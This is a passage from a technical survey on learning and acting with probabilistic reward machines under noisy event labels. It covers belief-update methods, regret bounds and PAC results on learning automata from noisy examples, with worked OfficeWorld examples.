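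The algorithm depends on sending the agent to collect missing data. Using recorded episodes of a fixed policy would avoid training the agent for each query, but the Hoeffding test would need a great many episodes. Even if each of 10,000 episodes supplied one sample and the samples split evenly between two histories, the test with α = $1/M^3$ would narrowly fail to distinguish a 90% chance of reward from a certain one.

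A fixed policy can also leave gaps that more data from the same policy cannot fill. If the policy always fetches coffee first, the table has no entry for visiting the office without coffee. An empty cell is compatible with any entry, so the learner may merge "nothing yet" and "coffee in hand" into a single state in which visiting the office earns a reward of 1 in 90% of cases. A new agent trained on this machine would skip the coffee. An agent that keeps exploring while it learns the machine would soon discover the error, because it would try visiting the office without coffee and could collect the missing samples.

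### Acting when the machine's state is visible

Learning is easier when the agent doesn't have to infer the states. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, study episodes of fixed length $H$ in an environment with $O$ observations and $A$ actions. They bound the regret after $T$ steps by

$$\tilde{O}\left( \sqrt{HOAT} + H^2 O^2 A^{3/2} + H\sqrt{T} \right),$$

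where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The number of machine states does not appear in the bound. According to Bourel and colleagues, the result assumes that the agent knows the machine's transition probabilities.

Once $T \geq H^3 O^3 A^2$, the first term dominates and matches the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. For 100-step episodes in OfficeWorld, this threshold is about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> steps. The guarantee therefore describes long-run behaviour, but Lin and Zhang also report that their algorithm outperformed earlier methods in several simulated environments. They also prove that an agent with an approximate planner can explore without any reward and later plan for whatever history-dependent reward it receives.

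In a December 2024 paper, Bourel and colleagues drop the assumption that the probabilities of each move are known, so the agent must estimate them. Their algorithm, UCRL-PRM, keeps a range of plausible values for each probability and follows the policy with the highest reward under the most favourable combination of those values. It recomputes the policy when the number of samples for any pair of observation and action, or of machine state and label, has doubled.

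The algorithm saves experience by estimating the environment and the machine separately. The agent learns how the squares connect once, whatever the machine's state, and it learns how often the coffee machine fails once, wherever it happens to stand. A general-purpose algorithm applied to the product would learn both again for every pair of square and machine state. With $Q$ machine states and at most $E$ relevant labels in each, one version of UCRL-PRM has a regret bound that grows as

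$$D \sqrt{(Q^2 E + O^2 A)\, T}, \quad \text{compared with} \quad D\, Q\, O \sqrt{A T}$$

for the general-purpose algorithm UCRL2, again ignoring logarithmic factors. $D$ is the expected time the agent needs to get between the two states of the product that are farthest apart. For the weak-coffee machine in OfficeWorld, with three relevant labels, the multipliers of $D\sqrt{T}$ are about 216 and 1,080, so the bound is five times smaller. The theory requires the agent to be able to reach every state from every other, so the task would have to restart after each delivery.

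Seeing the machine's state is a strong assumption in this example, because it lets the agent recognise a weak cup as soon as it is poured. If the agent can refill the cup, it will do so until the coffee is good, which takes 1.11 attempts on average, and every delivery will earn 1. An agent that learns the cup's quality only at the office earns 0.9 per delivery on average. However well it learns the reward machine, it keeps earning less than the first agent for as long as the task runs, so regret bounds for visible states do not apply to it. Bourel and colleagues leave efficient algorithms for hidden machine states to future work.

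*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) mentions a 2024 Bayesian method that infers reward machines from an expert's behaviour but is not guaranteed to identify the right one. It also describes PI-GLS, a 2026 method by Zhu and colleagues that infers a reward machine from uncertain event labels and gives the agent extra rewards based on a probability distribution over the machine's states.

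## Tracking a belief over machine states

When a reward machine moves at random, as in the weak-coffee task, the agent cannot always tell which state the machine is in. Faulty detectors cause the same problem even when the machine is deterministic and the agent has a correct copy of it. Suppose the agent picks up coffee and the detector misses it. The true machine moves to $u_1$, but the agent's copy stays in $u_0$ until the detector reports coffee, so an agent that relies on its copy goes back for a second cup.

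The agent therefore faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the next state and the reward still depend only on the current state and action, but the agent receives observations that may not reveal the state. Li and colleagues (2024) prove that acting with a known machine and uncertain labels is equivalent to a POMDP whose states are the pairs $(s, u)$. The observations are those of the original environment, so they never include $u$.

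In this framework, replacing one detector with another cannot change which policy is optimal, because a detector computes its output from past observations and actions that the agent already has. It can change how easily the agent finds that policy. Access to the true labels can change the optimal policy if part of the environment is hidden. In one example, the environment is in one of two states, each with probability 1/2, and stays there. The two states look identical, and each rewards a different action. An agent that sees the true labels can identify the state and earn 1 at every step, while an agent without them can only guess and earns 0.5 on average. If the agent observes the full state, the true labels add nothing, because the history already determines them.

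That last result would apply to OfficeWorld with a single fixed map, where an agent could learn from its rewards which square has the coffee. Parac and colleagues train on sets of ten maps and show the agent only its position, so the result does not apply to their experiments. The detector's readings there give the agent evidence it cannot get from its position.

### The belief update

Instead of committing to one state, the agent can keep a belief $\tilde{u}_t$, which assigns a probability to each state of the machine. The update considers every state the machine might be in and every label that might be true, and adds up the probabilities of the combinations that lead to each next state:

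$$\tilde{u}_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{u \in U} \sum_{L \in 2^{\mathcal{P}}} \tilde{u}_t(u) \, P(L \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \, \mathbf{1}[\delta^u(u, L) = u'].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The probability of a label is the product of the probabilities of its events, times $1 - p$ for each event it leaves out, where $p$ is that event's probability.

Parac and colleagues work through the Coffee task with the 0.99 detectors from their earlier example. At the start, neither detector fires, and the agent is almost certain that it has no coffee. It then steps left and the coffee detector fires. By Bayes' rule, this detection is correct with probability 0.6513.

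| Machine state | Belief before | Calculation | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (no coffee) | 0.9998 | 0.9998 × (1 − 0.6513) | 0.3486 |
| $u_1$ (coffee) | 0.0002 | 0.9998 × 0.6513 + 0.0002 | 0.6513 |
| $u_A$ (delivered) | 0.0000 | both events at once, or office from $u_1$ | 0.0001 |
| $u_R$ (decoration broken) | 0 | no chance of a decoration | 0 |

Suppose the agent now walks to the office and the office detector fires. Since that detection is real only 48% of the time, the belief in $u_A$ rises to 0.65 × 0.48, or about 0.31, with 0.34 remaining in $u_1$ and 0.35 in $u_0$. After two detections in the right order from detectors that are 99% accurate, the agent considers all three states about equally likely.

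PROB-IRM's policy is a neural network that takes this belief and the agent's observation as input. Parac and colleagues train it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Their 2024 version stored values in a table, so they had to divide the beliefs into a limited number of levels.

### How small errors accumulate

Steps without a detection also move the belief. When the coffee detector stays silent, the probability of coffee is still about 0.0002, so each silent step shifts that fraction of the belief from $u_0$ to $u_1$. Nothing shifts it back, because the Coffee machine has no edge from $u_1$ to $u_0$. After 500 silent steps, the belief in $u_1$ has reached

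$$1 - (1 - 0.00019)^{500} \approx 0.09.$$

This 9% is correct for an agent that lands on a random square at each step, since over 500 steps it may well have crossed a coffee square without a detection. It is far too high for an agent that has spent all 500 steps in one corner, where hundreds of readings of the same few squares without a detection make coffee very unlikely. With the more accurate detectors that correspond to a confidence of 0.8 in the experiments, the same calculation gives about 4%.

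The drift is more harmful when it moves belief into a terminal state, because it can end the episode early. In PROB-IRM's pseudocode, an episode stops when the environment ends it, when time runs out, or when the agent's total belief in the terminal states $u_A$ and $u_R$ reaches 0.5. Parac and colleagues ran the Coffee task with noisy detectors for coffee, decorations and the office, and found that the machine PROB-IRM learned worked better than the correct, handwritten one. They explain that belief in $u_A$ builds up over the episode and can end it too soon, and that the learned machine slows this build-up.

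A single false detection can also end an episode. If each detection has a confidence of 0.8, an agent that detects coffee has a belief of 0.8 in $u_1$. If the office detector then fires in the corridor, the belief in $u_A$ becomes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the episode stops before the agent delivers the coffee.

The update also does not use the fact that the episode is still running, which the agent knows for certain. Suppose the agent enters the office with a belief of 0.8 that it has coffee, the office detector is perfect, and the environment does not end the episode. The agent could conclude that it has no coffee and go back for some, but under the published update its belief in $u_A$ becomes 0.8. Setting the belief in $u_A$ and $u_R$ to zero while the episode continues would correct this for a known machine. However, PROB-IRM needs the disagreement between belief and outcome to decide when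 to relearn the machine.

### Thresholding, independent updating and learned predictors

In papers from 2022 and 2024, Li and colleagues compared several ways of acting with uncertain labels. Most of the methods appear in both papers under different names.

| Method | Name in 2022 | Name in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept each event whose probability is at least 0.5 and track a single machine state | Thresholding | Naive |
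| Apply the belief update above | Independent Belief Updating | Independent Belief Updating (IBU) |
| Train a model to predict the machine state from the whole history | Reward Machine State Modelling | Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM) |
| Ignore the machine and train a policy with memory | Recurrent Policy | Memory only |

Naive updates the machine state as if the most likely labels were true. One wrong label can put it in the wrong state, and every later prediction starts from that state. IBU keeps the uncertainty but treats the labels at different steps as independent, so a robot that digs ten times in the same square, which may not contain gold, becomes 97% sure it has gold.

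TDM estimates the probability of each machine state directly from the history, without combining labels with the update. In the 2022 version, Li and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on histories paired with the true machine state. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true state. A network that minimises this penalty outputs the correct probability of each machine state after any history the policy can produce. It can learn, for instance, that digging again in the same square adds nothing.

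The 2024 paper by Li and colleagues compares the three methods by their consistency. A method is consistent if, with some ideal detector (or, for TDM, some ideal predictor), it would output the exact probabilities $\Pr(u_t \mid h_t)$ after every history $h_t$. All three are consistent in fully observable environments, but only TDM is consistent in every POMDP. The ideal detector in fully observable environments makes no errors, so the result there offers limited reassurance about detectors that do.

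The counterexamples again use an environment that is permanently in one of two states, each with probability 1/2. An event A holds in one of them, and the machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ when A occurs. If the observations give no information about A, the correct belief stays at 1/2 for each machine state. Naive cannot represent this belief because it always assigns probability 1 to a single state.

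In the example for IBU, each observation now has a 50% chance of revealing the state. Suppose the first observation is uninformative and the second reveals that the agent is in the state where A never holds. The agent's belief in $u_1$ should be 0.5 after the first observation and 0 after the second. But the machine has no edge out of $u_1$, so the update cannot reduce that belief, whatever the detector outputs. IBU can move belief forward along the machine's edges, but it cannot use new evidence to reinterpret an earlier step, such as when an agent learns that a supposed coffee machine was a potted plant.

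### What the methods did in practice

In the 2022 experiments, Li and colleagues controlled the size of the errors. A robot had to dig up gold in one of four squares and carry it to a depot, where the episode ended. Each move reduced the reward by 0.05, so digging in every square was not worthwhile. The robot relied on handmade estimates of where the gold was, whose error grew with a parameter $\epsilon$. The errors were similar in size on every square in one version, while in the other the robot wrongly suspected gold in one particular square.

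Thresholding worked well when the errors were small, but failed whenever they pushed the estimate for any square to the wrong side of 0.5. IBU did poorly overall, usually because the robot kept digging in the same square. A corrected update, Belief Updating+, used the same estimates but did not raise its belief when the robot dug in the same square again. It was much more robust, which shows that the independence assumption was the main cause of IBU's failure. The correction is hard to extend to environments with too many states to list.

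The 2024 version of the task adds two squares of worthless iron pyrite, and the robot assigns one of them a 0.6 probability of being gold. Li and colleagues also gave the policies six yes-or-no inputs recording which of the promising squares the robot had already dug. The robot needs this information to choose where to dig next, but a belief of 0.6 in having gold does not include it. Even a perfect belief over machine states can therefore omit history needed to choose the next action.

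The three other environments are harder to observe:

- In Traffic Light, the car that cannot see the light when it reverses fetches a package beyond a junction and returns home. If it runs a red light, the penalty arrives only when it gets home.
- In Kitchen, the cleaning robot from the earlier hallway example earns 1 for leaving the house once its three chores, each with a 1/3 chance of being done already, are all taken care of.
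- In Colour Matching, a robot car reads the name of a colour, touches the pillar of that colour and enters a portal. There are 18 possible colours, and each wrong pillar costs 0.2.

Li and colleagues trained all the detectors and predictors for each environment on the same set of recorded episodes, with set sizes ranging from 103,000 steps in Traffic Light to 3.7 million in Colour Matching. They then ran each method eight times.

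| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Digs up pyrite and heads for the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same squares | Digs in several squares |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through red lights | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Wanders around outside | Enters and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

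TDM learned about as quickly as an agent with the true labels and reached about the same final performance. The memory-only method made little progress in any environment, although the history contains everything an optimal policy needs. The same pattern appeared in 2022, when Thresholding failed completely in Traffic Light and IBU failed completely in Kitchen.

The failures in Traffic Light and Kitchen have opposite causes. The light tends to be red less than half of the time, so Naive treats the car as having broken no rule after every blind crossing. IBU keeps some probability on "ran a red light", and the car learns to face the junction and wait. In Kitchen, the probability that all three chores were done from the start is 1/27, or about 4%. After ten steps outside, IBU estimates it at about 95%, so the robot has no incentive to go in.

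Naive succeeds in Kitchen even though its belief is usually wrong. Since each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done, it predicts that none are, which is true in only 30% of episodes. Because of this prediction, the robot enters the kitchen, where it can see which chores remain.

Good policies can also avoid situations where tracking is unreliable. Li and colleagues measured how much probability each method gave to the true machine state on 100 episodes of random behaviour, and TDM was the most accurate in every environment. In Colour Matching, the other two methods tracked the state poorly on these episodes, but policies that used them still succeeded. The uncertainty was greatest when the car was near the distance at which it counts as touching a pillar, and a trained car could drive closer.

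To be accurate, TDM must be trained on thousands of episodes labelled with the true machine state, which many agents will not have. Some of the machine's transitions may also be too rare to learn. An agent that is still inferring its machine has no true states to train on, and it would need a new predictor for each hypothesis because a predictor trained for one machine does not work for another. PROB-IRM therefore uses independent updating despite its known flaw.

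Naive and IBU can use any detector that recognises events, including one not trained for the task. Li and colleagues showed images of the Traffic Light grid to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and asked it for the colour of the car's square. On the recorded episodes, GPT-4o was nearly as useful for tracking the machine as a detector trained on true labels. They did not train a policy with it, and the images showed the grid from above, which makes recognition easier than it would be from a camera on a real road.

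### Cut-offs in PROB-IRM

Parac and colleagues tested PROB-IRM with fixed cut-offs in place of belief updating. When event labels had a confidence of 0.8, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but a cut-off of 0.9 left the agent with no events from which to learn a machine. They conclude that thresholding, unlike belief updating, needs either careful tuning or precise knowledge of the noise.

Each detector in the experiment either fires or does not, so the probability of an event is either about 0.8 or almost 0. Every cut-off between these values gives the same labels, and every cut-off above 0.8 gives no labels. The experiment therefore shows that thresholding fails badly with a bad cut-off, but not that belief updating works better than thresholding with a good one.

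A cut-off of 0.5, the natural choice and the one Li and colleagues use, would have worked in this experiment but can fail with other detectors. In the worked example with 0.99 detectors, the probability of coffee when its detector fires is 0.65, but the probability of the office when its detector fires is only 0.48. An agent using this cut-off would accept the coffee and reject every visit to the office, so its copy of the machine would never reach $u_A$. Belief updating would still move about half of the belief from $u_1$ to $u_A$.

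### Rewards and shaping over beliefs

Li and colleagues train their policies on the real rewards, although the finished policies can act without them. PROB-IRM instead calculates a reward from the agent's beliefs, by averaging $\delta^r$ over the moves the machine might have made:

$$\tilde{\delta}^r(\tilde{u}_t, \tilde{u}_{t+1}) = \sum_{u, u' \in U} \sum_{L \in 2^{\mathcal{P}}} \tilde{u}_t(u) \, P(L \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \, \mathbf{1}[\delta^u(u, L) = u'] \, \delta^r(u, u').$$

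If success earns 1, a dead end earns −1 and everything else earns 0, Parac and colleagues show that this equals the change in belief at the terminal states:

$$\tilde{\delta}^r(\tilde{u}_t, \tilde{u}_{t+1}) = \big(\tilde{u}_{t+1}(u_A) - \tilde{u}_t(u_A)\big) - \big(\tilde{u}_{t+1}(u_R) - \tilde{u}_t(u_R)\big).$$

When the office detector fired in the earlier example, the belief in $u_A$ rose from 0.0001 to about 0.31, so the agent would receive a reward of about 0.31. Without discounting, the rewards in an episode sum to the final belief in $u_A$ minus the final belief in $u_R$.

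The agent thus learns to end its episodes strongly believing it has succeeded, which is useful only if its beliefs are roughly right. For example, if the camera mistakes a potted plant for a coffee machine and the office detector is perfect, the agent earns 0.65 by walking to the office after one false coffee detection. If it first waits beside the plant for two more, it earns 0.96, minus a little for the delay, though it has no coffee in either case. An agent trained on the real rewards would earn nothing from the plant and could learn to ignore it.

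Since the main reward comes late, PROB-IRM also adds smaller rewards for progress. It uses potential-based shaping, which assigns a potential $\Phi(u)$ to each machine state and pays the agent $\gamma\Phi(u_{t+1}) - \Phi(u_t)$ at every step. These payments largely cancel out over an episode, which is why they do not change the set of optimal policies. Parac and colleagues set

$$\Phi(u) = |U| - d_{\min}(u, u_A), \qquad \tilde{\Phi}(\tilde{u}) = \sum_{u \in U} \tilde{u}(u) \, \Phi(u),$$

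where $d_{\min}$ is the number of edges on the shortest path to $u_A$. The extra reward over beliefs is then $\gamma\tilde{\Phi}(\tilde{u}_{t+1}) - \tilde{\Phi}(\tilde{u}_t)$.

The Coffee machine has four states. Both $u_0$ and $u_1$ are one edge from $u_A$, so their potential is 3, and $u_A$ has a potential of 4. If the agent goes from certainty in $u_0$ to equal belief in $u_1$ and $u_A$, with $\gamma = 0.9$, it receives

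$$0.9 \times (0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 4) - 3 = 0.15.$$

These potentials do not encourage the agent to fetch coffee, because $u_0$ has a direct edge to $u_A$ for grids where coffee and office share a square. Without that edge, $\Phi(u_0)$ would be 2. The detection that moves the belief to 0.35 and 0.65 would then give a shaping reward of 0.9 × (0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 3) − 2, or about 0.39, while a step that left the belief at $u_0$ would give −0.2.

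No path leads from the rejecting state $u_R$ to $u_A$, so the potential of $u_R$ is minus infinity in theory and a large negative number in practice. An agent that knows the machine's state receives this penalty only when it breaks a decoration, but an agent with a noisy decoration detector receives part of it whenever it shifts some belief to $u_R$. With a potential of −100, a belief of just 1% in $u_R$ would cancel about as much reward as a successful delivery earns.

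On the Coffee task, PROB-IRM learned faster and earned slightly higher returns with shaping than without it, although both versions ended at a similar level.

### Revising the labels instead

An agent can also use its readings to find out what is on each square before it consults the machine. The algorithm in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* stores a probability for every combination of square and event. At each step, it uses readings of the current square and other squares to update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then labels each square with the events whose probability is at least 0.5, and JIRP infers a machine from these labels as if they were certain.

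This avoids IBU's mistake with repeated readings because it accumulates evidence about the square instead of the machine state. A later reading that detects nothing can therefore cancel an earlier false detection on the same square.

An exact-consistency learner cannot work with labels that change from one episode to the next, since old and new traces would contradict each other. The algorithm therefore keeps two estimates. It updates one at every step and holds the other fixed, using the fixed estimate to label traces, infer the machine and train the policy. If the two differ by more than a set amount at the end of an episode, the algorithm replaces the fixed estimate with the current one and discards the machine, the value functions and all stored counterexamples.

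It measures the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions, summed over all squares and events. The size of this divergence does not always reflect whether the labels JIRP uses have changed. If the probability of coffee on a square rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the label changes, but the divergence is only 0.02. If it rises from 0.6 to 0.99, the label stays the same, but the divergence is 0.14. With a threshold between these two divergences, the algorithm would keep an outdated labelling in the first case and restart unnecessarily in the second.

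Between restarts, the fixed estimate may contain errors that no machine can fit, as in the workspace with the imaginary office. JIRP would then keep adding states. To prevent this, the paper suggests limiting the number of machine states and the number of episodes that supply counterexamples, and reverting to the last valid machine. The designer must then know an upper limit on the size of the true machine. A generous limit is safer but can make solving slow.

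The paper proves that the algorithm eventually infers a machine equivalent to the true one and learns a policy that accomplishes the task. The proof assumes that episodes are long enough and that, after some finite time, the estimated labels are more likely to be right than wrong. The model also treats events as independent, both on the same square and between squares. More readings help only if their errors vary, so they cannot correct a repeated error, such as a camera always mistaking the same potted plant for a coffee machine.

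The algorithm outperformed the version that never revised its labels, and it converged better than ordinary Q-learning and a double deep Q-network. The first comparison is more informative because both versions infer a reward machine. None of the three alternatives tracks a belief over machine states, so the results do not show whether revising labels or tracking a belief handles noise better.

The approach works best in a small environment where events stay in place. Parac and colleagues point out that its update relies on repeated visits to the same state, which an agent in a continuous environment may never make. In WaterWorld, the coloured balls move, so the agent can predict little about what it will touch at a position from what it touched there before.

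## What theory says about learning automata from noisy examples

Grammatical inference, the study of how to recover a language's grammar from sample strings, is decades older than reward machines. In its simplest form, the learner receives strings labeled "accepted" or "rejected" and looks for a finite automaton that classifies them the same way. For a reward machine, each string is a trace and its label is the trace's outcome.

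A finite sample rarely determines an automaton completely, so theorists usually require only a good approximation. Leslie Valiant proposed the probably approximately correct (PAC) criterion in 1984. It assumes that words come from a fixed probability distribution that the learner does not know, and it defines a hypothesis's error as the probability of misclassifying a word from that distribution. The learner must have probability at least 1 − δ of finding a hypothesis with error at most ε. The parameter δ allows for an unrepresentative sample, and ε allows for small mistakes.

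If every verdict is right, an exact-consistency learner meets this standard. A hypothesis with an error above ε agrees with all *m* random examples with probability less than (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, so if there are *N* candidates, (1/ε) ln(*N*/δ) examples are enough to eliminate every such hypothesis with probability 1 − δ.

An automaton with 4 states and 3 symbols has 12 transitions with 4 possible destinations each, and each state either accepts or does not. There are therefore 4<sup>12</sup> × 2<sup>4</sup>, or about 268 million, such automata. The Coffee machine is about this size if its symbols are coffee, office and decoration. A learner can reach an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence from 225 examples.

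### Choosing the fewest disagreements

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, study learning when each verdict is flipped independently with probability η. A single flipped verdict may leave no hypothesis consistent with all the examples, so they choose the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest.

A hypothesis with error *d* disagrees with a recorded verdict when exactly one of the two is wrong. This happens with probability

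$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta).$$

The true automaton therefore disagrees with a share η of the examples on average. As long as η is below 1/2, every hypothesis with an error above ε disagrees more often, by at least ε(1 − 2η). The learner needs enough examples to detect this gap. Using Hoeffding's inequality, Angluin and Laird prove that

$$m \geq \frac{2}{\epsilon^2 (1-2\eta_b)^2} \ln \frac{2N}{\delta}$$

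examples suffice, where $\eta_b$ is an upper bound on η that is itself below 1/2. For the automata with 4 states and 3 symbols, with $\eta_b = \eta$, this gives:

| Flipped verdicts (η) | Disagreements of the true automaton | Disagreements of an automaton with error 0.1 | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 4,600 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 26% | 12,800 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 42% | 115,000 |

These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary. Without noise, the formula gives about twenty times the 225 examples calculated earlier, mainly because it grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Angluin and Laird mention that Laird had already derived a sharper bound that grows only with 1/ε.

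The learner doesn't need to know η in advance, because it can estimate η from the lowest disagreement rate among the hypotheses. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries upper bounds of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on until the lowest observed rate is safely below the bound. If η is 0.2, the procedure will typically stop at 3/8. Using 3/8 instead of 0.2 in the formula raises the sample size from 12,800 to about 74,000.

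The theorem requires the errors to be unrelated to the word. Angluin and Laird give a counterexample for when they are related, adapted here to deliveries. Suppose every delivery is a success, but the scorer wrongly records failure for 48% of those at the front door and 60% of those at the back door. One delivery in ten goes to the back door. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the verdicts, while the rule "only front-door deliveries succeed" disagrees with 47.2%. The learner will therefore choose the wrong rule, and more data will make it more certain to do so.

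Errors that come in bursts are less of a problem. In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998), Kearns proves that a varying error rate makes efficient learning no harder than a constant one, if the average rate stays below a bound under 1/2 and the rates do not depend on the examples. Under these conditions, a scorer can get everything wrong for one afternoon. An adversary who can replace whole examples does far more damage. Angluin and Laird's approach then works only for error rates below ε/(1 + ε), or about 9% for ε = 0.1, and no other learner can tolerate more.

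In the agnostic setting, the learner cannot assume that any hypothesis in its class is correct. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) presents the first algorithm for this setting that provably outperforms choosing the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest examples. However, the algorithm's output may lie outside the original class, so a learner that started with four-state automata might not end up with one. That would be a drawback for an agent that needs to track a machine state.

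### Why computing is the obstacle

Angluin and Laird's bound applies to the number of examples, not to computing time. Doubling the number of states from 4 to 8 raises the sample size by a factor of only 2.6, because the bound depends on the logarithm of *N*, the number of automata. But *N* itself rises from 2<sup>28</sup> to 2<sup>80</sup>. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 38 million years, or several thousand years if the learner skipped automata that differ only in the names of their states.

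A solver can avoid much of this enumeration, but the problem remains hard in the worst case, because finding the *k*-state automaton with the fewest disagreements also determines whether any *k*-state automaton agrees with every example. That is the NP-complete problem JIRP already has to solve.

Noise can make an easy search hard. Suppose a task succeeds exactly when all the events in some unknown set occur, in any order. If the verdicts are correct, the learner can require every event that appears in all the successful examples. When some verdicts are wrong, Angluin and Laird prove that deciding whether a rule of this form disagrees with at most *c* examples is NP-complete.

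They also show that the learner can avoid this search by testing each event separately. If coffee is required, every success recorded without coffee is an error, so a share η of the coffee-free examples will be recorded as successes. If coffee is not required and some coffee-free examples really succeed, the share is higher. The resulting rule may not have the fewest disagreements with the examples, but it is accurate with high probability. Testing events separately is harder for an automaton, because the effect of "office" depends on the events before it.

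Parity is the standard example of a problem that noise seems to make intractable. In a corridor with *n* lamps, each on or off at random, the agent succeeds if an odd number of lamps in some unknown subset are on. An automaton needs only 2*n* + 1 states to track this: a start state and, after each lamp, one state for "odd so far" and one for "even so far". With 20 lamps, the automaton has 41 states, but there are about a million possible subsets.

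With correct verdicts, each episode gives a linear equation modulo 2, and *n* independent equations determine the subset. But one wrong verdict can change the solution completely. If 10% of verdicts are wrong, *n* equations are all correct with probability 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>. The learner could keep drawing new sets of equations until a solution fits fresh data, but on average this would take about 8 attempts for 20 lamps, 38,000 for 100 and more than 10<sup>22</sup> for 500.

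Kearns wrote in 1998 that no efficient noise-tolerant algorithm for learning parity was known, and cryptographers have since designed schemes whose security depends on none existing. Since small automata can compute parities, an efficient noise-tolerant learner for all automata could learn parity from noisy examples. Learning arbitrary automata from random examples is thought to be hard even without noise, but parity is easy to learn without noise, so it shows that wrong verdicts add a separate difficulty.

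### Statistical queries

Kearns introduced a restricted learner that makes statistical queries instead of seeing individual examples. In each query, it specifies a yes-or-no property of a word and its verdict, such as "contains coffee and succeeds", and receives an estimate of that property's probability, accurate to within a chosen tolerance. An efficient learner may make only a polynomial number of queries, and the tolerances must not be too small.

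Any class of rules that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable with classification noise at any rate below 1/2. The reason is that a learner can correct a frequency for noise even though it cannot correct a single verdict. Let *c* be the share of traces that contain coffee, *p* the share that contain coffee and succeed, and *q* the share that contain coffee and have a recorded success. Then

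$$q = (1-\eta)p + \eta(c-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q - \eta c}{1-2\eta}.$$

If half the traces contain coffee, 34% of all traces contain coffee and are recorded as successes, and η is 0.2, then the true share that contain coffee and succeed is (0.34 − 0.10)/0.6, or 40%.

Kearns shows that practically every class then known to be efficiently learnable without noise is also learnable from statistical queries. Parity is the notable exception, and he proves this without any unproven assumption. He calculates how much the answer to a query varies across all possible subsets of lamps. With 20 lamps, the standard deviation is at most 0.0005, and with 100 it is at most about 4 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. Almost every subset gives practically the same answer, so a query lets the learner rule out very few.

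So no efficient method based only on such frequencies can learn every small automaton. This is a worst-case result, and tasks like Coffee are much easier than parity. Successful Coffee traces always contain coffee, which a simple count can detect, whereas in the corridor no single lamp is correlated with success unless it is the only one that matters. The result also does not rule out methods that examine individual traces or choose which traces to produce.

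### When the events are wrong

A misfiring detector changes the word but not its classification, so Angluin and Laird's theorem does not cover it. Learning theorists call this attribute noise. Each example is a list of yes-or-no attributes, any of which may be flipped before the learner sees the example. A fixed-length trace fits this description if every event at every step counts as one attribute.

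*Learning K-DNF with Noise in the Attributes* (Shackelford and Volper, 1988) introduced the model. The main later results, in *Can PAC Learning Algorithms Tolerate Random Attribute Noise?* (Goldman and Sloane, 1992) and *On Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Examples* (Decatur and Gennaro, 1995), concern conjunctions, which require several attributes at once, and *k*-DNF rules, which accept if at least one of several conjunctions of up to *k* attributes holds.

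| Error rates of the attributes | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One shared rate, known | Conjunctions and *k*-DNF are efficiently learnable | Shackelford and Volper |
| One shared rate below 1/2, unknown | Conjunctions are learnable | Goldman and Sloane |
| Separate rates, known | Conjunctions and *k*-DNF are efficiently learnable | Decatur and Gennaro |
| Separate rates above 2ε, unknown | No learner can guarantee an error of at most ε | Goldman and Sloane |

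The impossibility result holds for any amount of data and computing time. Its proof constructs two different situations that produce identical data, as outlined in *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2020).

Suppose an agent collects coffee in half of its episodes and mail in half, but only one of the two matters for success. In 30% of episodes, the agent collects exactly one of them.

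| | Coffee matters | Mail matters |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of the coffee detector | 30% | None |
| Errors of the mail detector | None | 30% |
| Recorded coffee matches the outcome | 70% | 70% |
| Recorded mail matches the outcome | 70% | 70% |
| Both records match the outcome | 49% | 49% |

If coffee matters, the coffee record differs from the outcome only because of detector errors, while the mail record differs because the agent had one item without the other. If mail matters, the explanations swap, but the recorded data have the same distribution. The rules "coffee" and "mail" give different results in 30% of episodes, so any hypothesis is wrong in at least 15% of episodes in one of the two cases. In general, if the detector's error rate is above 2ε, any hypothesis has an error rate above ε in at least one case.

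A shared error rate removes the ambiguity, even if the learner doesn't know the rate. Suppose both detectors are wrong 10% of the time and coffee matters. The coffee record differs from the outcome in 10% of episodes, but the mail record differs in 34%, because it also differs in most episodes with only one item. The learner can choose the event whose record differs less. Knowing the separate rates also helps. If the mail detector is perfect and its record matches the outcome only 70% of the time, mail cannot be the event that matters.

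Choosing the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements is unreliable. If the agent has only one of the two items in 20% of episodes instead of 30%, and the coffee detector is still wrong 30% of the time, the record of the irrelevant mail matches the outcome better than the coffee record does, so the learner will choose mail no matter how many episodes it sees. Cheraghchi and colleagues show that trying all conjunctions of up to *k* attributes is safe only for error rates up to ε/(2*k*), or 2.5% for two events and ε = 0.1.

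Detectors in reward-machine experiments can have very different error rates, as the trained OfficeWorld classifiers did. Measuring each detector's error rate on correctly labelled data before learning the machine would therefore be worthwhile.

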